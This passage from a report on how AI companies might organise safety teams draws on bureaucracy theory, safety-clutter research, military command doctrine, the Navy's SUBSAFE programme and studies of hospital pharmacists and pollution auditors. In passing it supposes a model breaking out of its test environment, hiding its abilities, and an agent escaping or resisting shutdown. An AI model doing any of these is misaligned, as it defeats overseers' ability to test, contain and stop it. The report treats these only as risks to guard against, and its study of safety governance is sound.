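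The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy questioned whether senior officials want big budgets, since much of a bureau's money passes through to other people and a large staff is a burden to manage. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), he argued that they would rather reshape their bureau into a small, expert group that does interesting work close to the centre of power, and hand routine work to others. A head of AI safety might similarly prefer ten researchers studying deception in future models to fifty engineers checking this month's release. If he is right, we should look for self-justification in the work a unit chooses, even if the unit never asks for more staff.

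The best number of tests also depends on whose benefit counts. Suppose that the same tests protect outsiders too, so that their full value is 16Q − Q². Five tests would then be best for everyone taken together. The budget-maximising unit's four would be too many for the company, which prefers two, but closer to the public's ideal. A safety unit can therefore be smaller than is best for the public even if it exaggerates its own importance.

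### Safety work and safety clutter

The best field evidence comes from industries such as construction and energy, where safety staff try to prevent injuries to workers. David Provan had worked in safety for 15 years when cost cuts at a resources company meant that more than half of his team would have to leave. He said in *What Is the Role of a Safety Professional?*, from Safety Labs by Slice, that this forced him to ask what a safety team contributes, and he went to a university to find out.

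Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish safety work, which is what an organisation does to manage safety, from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. Prevention is extremely hard to demonstrate, so organisations offer evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan still see a point in safety work, because a company that couldn't convince outsiders it was doing enough might have to stop operating.

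To see what safety staff do in practice, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months. A researcher also spent more than 240 hours observing. They sorted the work into four kinds:

- social, which affirms that the organisation values safety
- demonstrated, which proves to outsiders that it is safe
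- administrative, which sets and follows rules
- physical, which changes the working environment

Provan and colleagues found no work aimed at reducing the risks to workers. The safety professionals often couldn't state the objective of a task, and their advice came second to line managers' goals. Provan called the results "scary".

Twelve people is a small sample, and the researchers chose the four categories in advance. A conversation that persuades an engineer to redesign a machine could be classed as social work at the time. *Smoke screen safety*, a critical essay, rejects the categories altogether, arguing that safety is about helping people tackle risk.

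Rae, Provan and their colleagues call safety work that doesn't make operations safer "safety clutter". Rae told Safety Labs by Slice that they pooled what they had seen during long periods of fieldwork on other projects, without running a dedicated study, and then asked practitioners what they would dispute in the tentative conclusions. Much of the clutter came from duplication. One subcontractor's worker needed five inductions before starting work, because the client and the contractor each had a general one and one for the project, and the site had its own. Each organisation had to show its auditors that the worker had done the induction. Other clutter came from applying a rule too widely, or from adding so many steps to a procedure that it no longer suited the job.

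Clutter accumulates because adding a requirement is easier than removing one. Rae once heard a general manager for safety complain about "take 5s", short risk checks that workers complete before starting a task. The manager could have introduced them on a whim, but to remove them he would have needed the board's approval and evidence that they didn't work.

Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues found much the same thing in *Safety clutter* (2026). They held three day-long discussions with 29 construction safety experts, and one researcher spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 sites. They concluded that an activity is rarely clutter in itself. A briefing about heat is useful, but one supervisor described a crew hearing the same one in three meetings in a day, for the same task. "They just add stuff without actually seeing if it works or not," a superintendent said.

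Companies based some of the clutter on their total injury rate, which they treated as a reliable sign of the risk of serious injury. The evidence doesn't support that use, according to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026). An AI company could easily make the same mistake with the share of rude or illegal requests that its chatbot refuses, which is easy to count but a poor guide to whether the model could help somebody build a weapon.

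None of this proves that clutter hurts anyone. Raheemy and colleagues recorded what people found wasteful but did not test whether removing it reduced injuries. Workers can also be wrong about which checks protect them. Rae admits that the evidence is thinnest on whether clutter does active harm. Critics of safety bureaucracy from the "New View" school, in which Dekker is prominent, have struggled to show that their alternatives are better. Raiden quotes a 2020 review in which Cooper found no peer-reviewed evidence that New View ideas work in practice.

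### Gatekeepers, service units and embedded staff

Under a precondition arrangement, the safety unit controls a release gate. Everyone will blame it if a dangerous model gets through, but few people will notice if a useful product arrives a month late. It therefore has reason to add requirements, like the extra four weeks of testing in the earlier example. Meeting those requirements also takes other people's time. *Paperwork and Bureaucracy* (Bennett and Johnson, 1979) models how US federal agencies used forms to shift the cost of their work onto private companies. In the model, agencies that had to compensate the companies would employ fewer people and produce less. Similarly, a safety unit that asks the product team for a 60-page safety report might ask for ten pages if the hours came out of its own budget.

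Independence may make this worse. Rae suspects that safety staff who have no say in hiring, purchasing or design can influence people only by creating paperwork for them. He calls the link tentative, because some of that paperwork may be essential.

A gatekeeper can also be too obliging. Provan advises safety staff who have formal authority to use it flexibly. If a project meets nine of ten criteria and the unmet one carries little risk, he would approve it, because this wins the project team's trust and gives him more influence later. That may be sensible on a building site, where people have long experience of what goes wrong, but the gatekeeper for a new AI model may not know enough to judge whether the unmet criterion carries little risk.

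A service unit has to show executives that it is busy and keep product teams willing to use it. It can show executives a count of its reviews, even if no review has ever changed a launch. One senior safety professional told Provan that the most valuable part of the job was 20 conversations a week that passed information between departments and prevented problems. The organisation couldn't see those conversations, but it got upset when a report due on Wednesday arrived on Thursday. A unit under that pressure will write its reports on time and have fewer conversations.

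Safety units are also tempted to keep product teams happy, much as auditors are tempted to please paying clients. Safety coordinators on Danish building projects felt torn between being "the policeman" and "the pleaser", according to the Safety and Health Innovation Network's research review, *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026). They believed they had a duty to stop unsafe work, but also thought they could do their job only if they stayed on good terms with the project team and suggested solutions that let production continue.

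Embedded staff have less need to defend a separate budget, and they work closely enough with engineers to notice when a check is useless. But they are more exposed to the problem in Staw's experiment. An engineer who helped choose a model's safeguards in March may have to decide in June whether they have failed, and saying so would mean admitting her own mistake. Rae describes people who make a decision first and write the risk assessment afterwards, partly to reassure themselves that they were right. An embedded safety engineer could likewise write a thorough, sincere defence of the product.

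Product teams justify themselves too. Their heads also want more staff and computing time, and may defend a launch date even when the reason for it no longer applies. An executive who has spent $500m training a model is in a similar position to Staw's students, but also has a career at stake. Leaders may keep a safety team mainly to reassure regulators and customers, in which case the safety staff didn't cause the decoupling and may resent it. Unlike a safety team, a product team can point to revenue within weeks, and the harm it causes may fall on people whose losses don't appear in the company's accounts. A company that asks only its safety staff to prove their worth will therefore tend to underfund them.

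### What a quiet year proves

A safety team that prevents a disaster usually can't show that it did. Suppose that a company without a safety team would have a 2% chance of disaster each year. A good team halves that chance, while a useless team leaves it unchanged. A year without a disaster then has a probability of 99% under the good team and 98% under the useless one, so it is almost no evidence either way. An observer who started out thinking the two equally likely would have to watch about 227 quiet years in a row before the odds reached ten to one in favour of the good team, since (0.99 ÷ 0.98)²²⁷ is about 10. (The percentages are invented, and a real company's risk would change with every model.)

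The team could also be needless because the company's models were never capable of causing a disaster, in which case every year would be quiet. A run of quiet years is therefore slightly better evidence that the team is needless than that it is good, and a chief executive who wants to cut costs can truthfully say so. A single disaster would double the odds that the team is useless rather than good, even though a good team would still see a disaster once a century on average.

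This is why even an honest safety team ends up reporting on its activities. To report on its effectiveness, it needs to measure events that happen more often than disasters. A company could hide known flaws in a test model and count how many the team finds, which would help tell a good team from a useless one. It could also skip a check on a random half of its low-risk updates and compare how many problems customers report between the two halves. Neither experiment would establish whether catastrophic danger exists, and a needless team could still find every hidden flaw. Establishing whether the danger exists requires evidence about what the models can do.

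### Expiry dates, outside review and recorded predictions

Niskanen proposed three remedies: letting bureaus compete for the same work, paying senior officials more if they deliver a given output on a smaller budget, or contracting the work out. All three work badly when nobody can measure the output. A safety head offered a bonus for spending less could earn it by testing less carefully, and product heads who could choose between rival safety teams might choose the more lenient one. Miller and Moe found that, even in theory, competition and privatisation don't necessarily improve matters.

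An expiry date deals more directly with clutter. A requirement would lapse after, say, a year unless somebody made the case for keeping it, so a manager who wanted to remove it would no longer have to prove that it should go. But people may keep a requirement even when the evidence is against it. Rae used to hope that controlled trials would allow companies to drop useless activities. He and his colleagues ran some and concluded that certain activities did more harm than good, but the companies that had helped with the trials kept doing those activities.

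Logan Water, an Australian water utility, is a more hopeful case. In 2019, it began a trial of five safety controls, including permits, inductions and prompt cards that told workers to stop and think. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* reports that the trial found the cards were a waste of time and should go, while permits were worth keeping but needed caution. The utility then began introducing the changes.

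Expiry dates would be dangerous for checks against rare disasters, because those checks can't produce fresh evidence of their value every year. A company could instead let a particular test expire but keep the duty to check for that hazard, so that staff have to find a better test or renew the old one. The company could also add requirements more slowly. Rae now thinks an accident investigation should identify the problem and suggest hypotheses, and that the company should try out several solutions before it makes one a rule.

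Outside reviewers have no stake in the unit's budget or its past decisions, but if they judge documents, the safety team will write more of the paperwork they are supposed to question. Provan cites Andrew Hopkins's work on the disaster at Queensland's Moura coal mine, which had passed a series of audits. Hopkins concluded that an experienced visitor with a blank sheet of paper could have talked to a few people and known within half a day what needed fixing. Reviewers of an AI safety team should likewise talk to the engineers and ask which launches changed because of a test. They should also ask whether the company should run the test at all, since the overgrown unit Niskanen describes would pass a review of its costs.

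Recording predictions in advance is the most promising remedy for exaggeration. If a safety team puts the chance of finding a serious flaw at 30% before each of 20 launches, it should find one in about six of them. If the launches are independent and the estimates are right, the chance of finding serious flaws in at most one launch is less than 1%. A result that low would suggest that the team overstates the danger or that its tests miss flaws. The team can also write down what result would persuade it to retire a test, before anyone's reputation depends on the answer.

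Somebody outside the team would have to decide what counts as a serious flaw, or the team could find six by lowering its standards. A good record on ordinary flaws is only weak evidence that the team is right about catastrophes, which are too rare to test its forecasts against. The product team should record forecasts too, such as how many customers the company would lose by delaying a launch a month, because executives weigh those claims against the safety team's when they decide whether to launch.

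## Military doctrine on support, protection and safety

Even a safety team with a good record of predictions will struggle if nobody has decided who directs its work and whose needs come first. Armies have to settle this in writing because specialists such as gunners and engineers often work for commanders outside their own units. Military doctrine, the official guidance on how forces should operate, sets out several ways to lend a unit to another commander.

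### Lending a unit without giving it away

The US armed forces have two chains of command below the Secretary of Defense. The operational chain directs missions, while the administrative chain handles matters such as personnel, training, equipment and discipline. A unit can therefore take its orders from one headquarters while another looks after its people. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* (2022), its manual on operations, builds on this division. (The Army issued a new edition in March 2025, as Maxwell noted in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)* (2025), so some details may have changed.)

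In a command relationship, a unit takes orders from the headquarters it joins. An assigned unit usually stays for years. An attached unit stays for a limited time, often months, and its new commander also takes over its training, maintenance and supplies. Operational control typically covers a single mission lasting perhaps a few days. Under operational control, the new commander can give the unit tasks and reorganise it, but its parent headquarters still looks after its people and equipment.

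In a support relationship, a unit keeps its own commander while helping other units. A unit in direct support serves one other unit and answers its requests directly. A unit in general support serves the whole force. A reinforcing unit helps another unit of its own kind, as when a second artillery battalion adds its fire because the first can't fire enough. The last column of the table gives a possible equivalent for each at an AI company.

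| Relationship | Who sets the unit's tasks | Who sets its priorities | Who sustains it | Equivalent safety team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | New headquarters | New headquarters | New headquarters | Engineers who belong permanently to the product team |
| Attached | New headquarters | New headquarters | New headquarters, for the time being | Researchers who move onto the product team's budget until launch |
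| Operational control | New headquarters | New headquarters | Parent headquarters | Researchers who take orders from the product head for one launch, while the safety head still sets their pay |
| Direct support | Its own commander, in response to requests | The unit it supports | Parent headquarters | A testing group that works for one product but reports to the safety head |
| Reinforcing | Its own commander, in response to requests | The unit it reinforces, then its parent | Parent headquarters | Extra testers who help that group before a big launch |
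| General support | Its own commander | Parent headquarters | Parent headquarters | A central team that serves every product |

Under the Army's direct support arrangement, specialists can work inside a team without belonging to it. An artillery commander in this role focuses on the needs of one combat unit and recommends gun positions that suit its plan, but remains under the artillery's own headquarters. A safety engineer could likewise sit with the product team and attend its meetings while the safety head decided her pay and promotion. JP Morgan's risk managers also had two bosses, but the Army's terms explicitly list what each boss controls.

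The U.S. Army assigns specialists to support a unit, rather than placing them under its command, when their own commander knows better how to employ them, when they serve several units at once, or when they belong to a unit at least as senior as the one they are helping. The first two reasons apply to many AI safety teams. A product head may not know how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities, and the people who do know are probably testing other products too.

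In direct support, the supported unit sets the priorities, so a product head who dislikes a test could put it at the bottom of the list every week without refusing it. General support prevents this, but product teams then have to wait while the safety head decides whose launch to test first. A company could split a safety engineer's time, for example by letting the product head direct four days a week and the safety head direct the fifth.

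Two weaker powers are also useful. An officer with coordinating authority can require other units to consult but can't make them agree, and has to refer a serious disagreement to whoever granted the authority. A safety head with this power could insist on a meeting before a launch and take any serious dispute to the chief executive. A commander can also authorise a subordinate to deal directly with another headquarters, provided the subordinate keeps the commander informed. An embedded safety engineer would need similar authority to share a worrying result with the central safety team without first asking the product head's permission.

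None of these support relationships lets the supporting unit forbid an attack. They are well-organised ways for one unit to serve another, so a company that wants a release gate has to create it separately.

Written definitions don't guarantee that people understand them. *Operations, Operational Level, Operational Control*, an article on a US military website, deals with confusion over these terms inside a senior Army headquarters. But the Joint Staff J7, the branch that helps train US joint headquarters, advises against making command relationships depend solely on personal ones, partly because forces rotate. Similarly, a safety head whose influence depends on a friendship with the chief executive will lose that influence when either of them leaves.

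### Whose work comes first

In joint operations, which involve more than one service, a superior names one commander as supported and others as supporting. The supporting commanders help the supported commander but don't become subordinate to that commander in general. An army headquarters may support the other services in one phase of a campaign and receive their support in the next. In an amphibious landing, the choice of supported commander also determines who gets priority for resources.

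A commander can also designate a main effort, the unit whose success matters most at that moment. There is only one at a time, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Operational Maneuver From the Sea…Making It Work*. The association's *On Main Effort* explains that designating one forces commanders to decide which task is most important, and lets everyone else know whom to help when they have to act on their own initiative.

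At an AI company, the product team might be the main effort in the month before a launch, while safety staff test what it builds. If a model then broke out of its test environment, the chief executive could make the safety team the main effort. Product engineers would stop adding features and start retrieving logs, and the safety team would get first claim on computing time. Once the safety team had contained the problem, the product team could become the main effort again.

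Naming a main effort is more useful than announcing that safety is always the top priority, because engineers then know whose request to answer first. But a company with a launch every month may never make safety the main effort, so it would help to decide in advance which events trigger the switch.

Units that protect others also have to choose whom to protect. The U.S. Army warns that a force spread across many islands may have more places to defend than its air defence units can cover. Troops on remote islands then rely more on their own passive measures. A safety team of 30 people at a company with 100 products has the same problem. It has to concentrate on the most dangerous models and teach the other product teams to do basic checks themselves, so a central safety unit doesn't relieve product teams of responsibility.

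### Who may accept a risk

Soldiers can't avoid danger, so Army rules on safety concern which dangers are worth accepting and who decides. Staff identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and look for controls that would reduce it. A commander decides whether to accept the danger that remains, called the residual risk. The unit then puts the controls in place and checks that they work.

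The first rule is to accept no unnecessary risk. A risk is unnecessary if the unit could remove or reduce it and still accomplish the mission. Commanders should accept a risk only when the benefit outweighs the possible loss. Joint doctrine, as quoted by the U.S. Army, describes risk management as making decisions that "balance risk cost with mission benefits".

In the invented launch described earlier, the product head declined a four-week test because it would have cost the company $40m and saved it only $16m. Under the Army's first rule, she would have to ask whether the company could run the test and still accomplish its mission. If the mission is to sell a good model this year, the company could do both, so skipping the test is an unnecessary risk. If the mission is to launch before a rival does next week, the test would make the mission fail. Whoever defines the mission therefore has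 a lot of control over which risks count as necessary, and at an AI company that is usually the product side.

The second rule is to make risk decisions at the right level of command. The Griffon's *Enhance Decision Making*, an article for Army readers, explains that the responsible commander at the appropriate level decides how much risk to tolerate and whether to accept any remaining risk. A junior officer may accept a small risk but must refer a large one to a superior. U.S. Army Europe's *AE Pam 385-15-6* (2019) lists who may accept the risk of departing from a safety standard and matches military ranks to civilian grades so that the levels are clear.

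An AI company could write a similar list. A team leader might be allowed to accept the risk that a chatbot will be rude, while the chief executive and the board would decide whether to accept a small chance of mass casualties. This would prevent a product head from accepting a danger on behalf of the whole company. However, a commander mostly accepts risks for troops under their own command, while an AI company's board may be accepting risks for people outside the company, and the list wouldn't give those people a say.

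The Army's safety officer advises on these decisions but doesn't make them. The officer has direct access to the commander, so warnings don't have to pass through the operations staff, who want the mission to go ahead and might soften them. A safety head at an AI company who can go straight to the chief executive has the same advantage. But the commander can hear a warning and still accept the risk, and an adviser whose career depends on the commander may hesitate to bring bad news, as Zais's finding about staff officers' ratings suggests.

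In this system, safety limits what a commander may do, but it doesn't always come first. A commander may order a dangerous river crossing under fire if the mission requires it, but should make sure the life jackets have been checked. This is a weaker requirement than O'Neill's at Alcoa, where safety was a precondition. The US Navy moved closer to O'Neill's approach after it lost a submarine.

### SUBSAFE and the right to dive

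USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) told Congress what the Navy thought had happened. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the inspection didn't delay the ship. About 14% were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. At least one probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks.

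The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could go, and within two months created the Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE. A submarine now needs a certificate before its sea trials and must pass a second review before unrestricted operations. The certificate covers design, materials, construction and testing. It depends on written evidence from each stage, such as weld records signed by the person who did the work. If the evidence is missing, the Navy won't certify the submarine, however good the work was.

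Sullivan described three separate authorities at the Navy's shipbuilding headquarters:

- Programme managers run the construction or maintenance of their submarines and are responsible for cost and schedule. They must also meet the safety requirements.
- Technical authorities set the standards and decide whether to allow an exception.
- The submarine safety and quality assurance office manages SUBSAFE and audits the organisations that do the work.

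The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official, with the other two present and in agreement. Any of the three can stop the process until they resolve a problem. This arrangement makes it harder for one person to both argue a case and judge it. The person under pressure to finish on time can't waive a requirement, and the people who write the requirements don't audit whether shipyards follow them.

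The separation is incomplete because the safety office sits within the undersea warfare directorate, whose head also certifies submarines coming out of major maintenance.

SUBSAFE is also narrow, covering only whether a submarine can keep water out and return to the surface if it floods. Fire, weapons and the reactor have their own safety programmes, and SUBSAFE doesn't cover whether the submarine completes its mission. An AI company could likewise apply its strictest rules to only a few things, such as preventing an AI agent from escaping its test environment and ensuring that staff can shut it down. The safety team would then have fewer requirements to inflate.

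No submarine certified under SUBSAFE has ever been lost at sea, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the programme. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. In the 40 years up to Sullivan's testimony it lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. *Scorpion* wasn't certified, and Sullivan said the evidence suggested that the programme wouldn't have prevented its loss.

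Luck is a poor explanation for this. At the old rate, the Navy would have expected about 13 losses in those 40 years, and if losses are independent, the chance of having at most one is about 1 in 40,000. But the old rate is an average over half a century in which submarines changed enormously. If better engineering had already cut it to one loss every ten years by 1963, the Navy would have expected four losses, and the chance of at most one would be about 9%. These figures also don't account for the number of submarines or the time they spent at sea.

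Other changes also followed the *Thresher* disaster. NAVSEA describes widespread reviews of designs and specifications, and the limit on diving depth would have helped immediately. The Navy applied its new rules to the whole fleet, so there was no comparison group. The people praising the programme also run it. SUBSAFE plausibly prevented some losses, but the record can't show how many, or whether the division among three authorities mattered more than better pipe joints.

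The 1980s provide better evidence of how such a programme can weaken. Safety can turn from a precondition back into a priority without anyone changing the written rule. The Navy ordered a full evaluation in 1984 and set up the independent safety office in 1985. Audits then found discrepancies, and a senior review group found that past success had made people complacent. They had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. No certified submarine had sunk during those years, so counting losses would not have revealed the decline. The Navy learned of it from audits and from smaller failures in safety equipment.

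The Navy tries to prevent this with annual training, in which staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Designers and senior managers also routinely go on sea trials, so some of the people who vouch for a submarine risk their lives on it. AI executives who approve a release usually face no more personal risk from it than anyone else.

NASA was already studying the Navy's methods before it lost the space shuttle *Columbia* in February 2003, and the board that investigated the accident later used SUBSAFE as a comparison. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) noted that an organisation independent of the Navy's programme managers checked compliance, and suggested that NASA consider adopting the same structure. This structure would be harder to copy at an AI company. The Navy can specify how strong a pipe joint must be and then test it, though even its requirements needed 37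 changes in the first 11 years. No one yet has an equally reliable standard for whether a new model will behave safely, so a safety team could certify that engineers had followed every requirement and still approve a dangerous model.

### Central and local duties in Britain

Britain's Ministry of Defence has to organise safety across settings including nuclear submarines, training exercises and offices. Its *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026), which took effect on 1 September, divides the work among a central policy team, the parts of the ministry that carry out dangerous activities, and a separate regulator.

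The central team, under the Director of Defence Safety and Support, writes common policy, defines the skills that safety staff need and checks whether other parts of the ministry follow the policy. Four Defence Areas, such as the armed forces and the nuclear enterprise, manage their daily risks themselves, and their leaders must provide the money and people to keep their own activities safe. The Defence Safety Authority regulates, inspects and investigates from outside the safety function. Its head can act as an independent adviser to the ministry's senior safety committee.

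At an AI developer, the product heads would own the risk and pay to reduce it, a central safety team would set the rules, and a third group would inspect the results. Product heads would then have a reason to care about both the cost and the effect of safety measures, and the people who wrote a rule would not be the only judges of whether it works. The government's internal auditors also examine the central safety function, which is one way to catch a safety unit that has begun working to justify its own existence.

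The central team has some influence over the safety staff in the four Areas. The director or a nominee sits on the panels that choose senior safety leads and contributes to the leads' performance reports. A lead can still work for an Area's commander, but the commander isn't the only person who affects their career. A company with embedded safety engineers could copy this without moving anyone to a different team. Engineers could then disagree with the product head at less risk to their careers, though how much less would depend on whose opinion counted more in promotions.

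British practice also requires more safety than simple cost-benefit analysis would. The Areas must make risks tolerable and reduce them until any further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. In the launch example, the first four weeks of testing avoided $64m in losses for everyone. If the delay had cost $80m instead of $40m, simple cost-benefit analysis would reject the test, but the British standard would probably still require it, because $80m isn't grossly more than $64m. The next four weeks, at $40m for a benefit of $4m, would be much easier to refuse.

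If an Area can't afford to reduce a risk far enough, its leaders must escalate the problem without delaying to look for money locally. A risk that they still can't reduce enough, or one that seriously threatens life, goes to the Secretary of State for Defence. In an emergency, an Area leader's direct subordinate can raise it with the Secretary of State without waiting for the normal committees. The activity should stop in the meantime, unless ministers have already endorsed an overwhelming operational need for it.

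Like a release gate, the rule makes stopping the default while people disagree. It is stricter than the US Army's general advice to balance risk and benefit, but it still allows the mission to take priority over safety in some cases.

The Ministry of Defence also appoints duty holders for some high-risk activities. These are named people responsible for keeping a particular activity safe, and most must accept the appointment in writing. The idea spread after the Nimrod review, which examined a fatal aircraft fire in 2006. Appointing a duty holder gives one person the clear responsibility that the AI coders in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment lacked.

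The structure has its own weaknesses. The senior safety committee can challenge Area leaders but can't allocate money or decide how to reduce a particular risk. Its chair, the ministry's top civil servant, also leads one of the four Areas, so the committee has to scrutinise its own chair's work. Several of its other members run the activities it oversees. The structure is too new to have results.

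### Where the military analogy breaks down

"Friction" has a different meaning in military writing. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used it for the countless small difficulties that make simple things hard in war, such as bad weather, tired soldiers and false reports. These would slow an army even if everyone in it agreed. A computing cluster failing the night before a safety test would be friction in this sense. This report uses the word for conflict between teams, such as when a product team won't give testers access to the model.

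The two problems also need different remedies: spare computers and a practised backup plan help with the first, while the second needs someone to decide who is entitled to access. Each problem can make the other worse. Every approval adds a handover where a file can get lost, and a lost file looks like obstruction to people who already distrust each other.

A more serious limit is that doctrine is advice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Capstone Series* describes joint doctrine as official advice and puts the commander's judgment above it in all situations. A manual can therefore establish how direct support is supposed to work, but not whether artillery units in direct support get on better with the infantry than units in general support. Armies have reason to keep arrangements that work, since failures kill people, but they also keep some out of habit. An AI company can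 use the definitions as a list of options, but they don't include measurements of each option's effects.

The military also has a common commander who can impose a support relationship between units. A chief executive can do this for a safety team and a product team, but often has to persuade senior researchers who could leave for a rival. Competing AI companies have no common commander, so nobody can order one to support another by delaying its launch while a dangerous flaw is fixed. A government could fill part of this role by law.

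Careers also differ. The Army rotated officers in the battalions Zais studied, so an adviser could later become a commander and had reason to understand both jobs. An AI safety researcher may never run a product. A company could rotate people, but a specialist in detecting deception may make a mediocre product manager, and time away from research could hurt her job prospects elsewhere.

A soldier who disobeys a lawful order can face prosecution, while an engineer who ignores an internal safety rule usually risks only their job. A company that copies a military chain of command therefore can't enforce it as strongly. An employee who thinks a launch is reckless can also resign, which an officer can't always do. This freedom can help safety staff, but when they use it, the company loses the people who were most willing to object.

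## Experiments and statistical studies from medicine, auditing and banking

Studies of hospitals, factory regulation and banking provide some of the measurements that military manuals lack. None compared all three arrangements in one organisation. Each covers a narrower feature, such as where a checker works, who pays them or how senior they are, so the results need some interpretation before they can be applied to an AI company.

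### A pharmacist on the ward round

Hospital pharmacists have traditionally worked as a service unit. A doctor orders a drug, and a pharmacist who knows little about the patient checks the order afterwards. In *Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events*, Leape and colleagues (1999) measured what happened when a senior pharmacist joined the doctors' rounds in an intensive care unit. The pharmacist also stayed on the unit during the morning to answer questions and was on call for the rest of the day.

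The researchers counted preventable patient injuries caused by prescribing errors. They reviewed the records of 150 randomly selected patients from the intensive care unit and 125 from a coronary care unit, which had no pharmacist on its rounds.

| Preventable injuries per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care unit, where the pharmacist joined rounds | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| Coronary care unit, for comparison | 10.9 | 12.4 |

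Injuries fell by 66% in the unit with the pharmacist and hardly changed in the other. The pharmacist made 366 recommendations about drug orders, and doctors accepted 362 of them.

The hospital didn't need extra staff for this, because the pharmacist had previously spent the time checking and correcting orders that doctors had already sent, which meant phone calls and rework for the nurses. On the round, a doctor could change the dose before writing it down. Doctors also had good reason to want the help, since they spend about 5% of their time thinking about drugs, according to Leape (quoted in the Harvard Gazette, 2000).

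An acceptance rate of 99% could mean that the pharmacist had a lot of influence, or that the pharmacist only suggested things the doctors would agree to. Safety staff who want to stay welcome on a product team might well limit their suggestions in the same way. But injuries also fell, so if the pharmacist caused that decline, at least some of the advice must have mattered.

The study can't fully settle that. The hospital chose which unit got the pharmacist, and only the patient records were selected at random. More than a year passed between the two periods, and the unit could have changed in other ways in that time. The researchers also thought the pharmacist's personality and willingness to cooperate were critical, and the study included only one pharmacist.

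Later studies mostly reached similar conclusions, though each has flaws. Kucukarslan, Peters and Mlynarek (2003), in *Pharmacists on rounding teams reduce preventable adverse drug events*, moved the test to general medical wards. Preventable injuries were 78% lower on the ward with a pharmacist on rounds, according to *Study confirms importance of hands-on patient care* (2003). However, that ward had two pharmacy staff and the comparison ward had one, so the benefit may have come partly from the extra person, wherever that person worked.

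In Amsterdam, Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues tested a cheaper version, described in *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit*. Pharmacists reviewed orders on about three days a week, for an average of two and a half hours a day, and raised problems at the doctors' daily meeting. Prescribing errors fell from 190.5 to 62.5 per 1,000 patient-days. The doctors agreed with 74% of the recommendations during this period, well below the 99% in Boston. Over the whole study, they agreed least often (45% of the time) about which drug to choose, so they were more willing to let a pharmacist correct a dose than question the choice of drug.

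Actual harm in Amsterdam fell from 4.0 to 1.0 cases per 1,000 patient-days, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and was based on about two cases before the change and six after it. The study had no comparison unit. The pharmacists also counted the errors their own work was supposed to reduce, and an issue was classed as an error only if a doctor agreed. An AI safety team that reported its success this way would deserve some suspicion, even if everyone involved was honest.

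*Impact on Patient Outcomes of Pharmacist Participation in Multidisciplinary Critical Care Teams* (2019) combined 14 studies and found that the odds of a preventable drug injury were 74% lower with a pharmacist on the intensive care team. In *Critical care pharmacists in intensive care units* (2025), Imam, Almurayeh and colleagues combined 16 studies and found that the odds of any drug injury were 61% lower. The results varied a great deal between studies, and one study supplied 30,023 of the 37,925 patients. Both reviews included studies without random assignment, so hospitals that could afford an intensive care pharmacist may have been better in other ways too.

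Putting a pharmacist on the ward probably reduces errors. But this is evidence about where and when specialists should give advice, much more than about whom they should report to. The Amsterdam pharmacists worked on the ward but still belonged to the hospital's pharmacy department, much like Army specialists in direct support.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Unlike a doctor who prescribes the wrong dose, a factory can gain from a false pollution report. The Indian state of Gujarat offered a chance to test the effect of auditor independence in that situation. Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory chose and paid.

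The system had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and risked losing their licence if they filed inaccurate reports. But factories in the ordinary system reported paying about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about $800 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

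Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. For two years, these factories had four new conditions:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
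- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeated ones earned more.

The researchers also had colleges repeat readings at some factories under the old system. For dust from factory boilers, auditors reported that 7% of readings were over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

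The new conditions cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new conditions applied. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Nor did it come only from paying firms enough to audit honestly, because the extra income would have helped them at all their factories.

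Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water, and almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. This is probably because factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

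The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements, because every factory in the treatment group got all three. It therefore isn't evidence that any one of them would be enough. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if factories can still choose their auditors, they will keep hiring those known to be lenient, even with a few repeat measurements.

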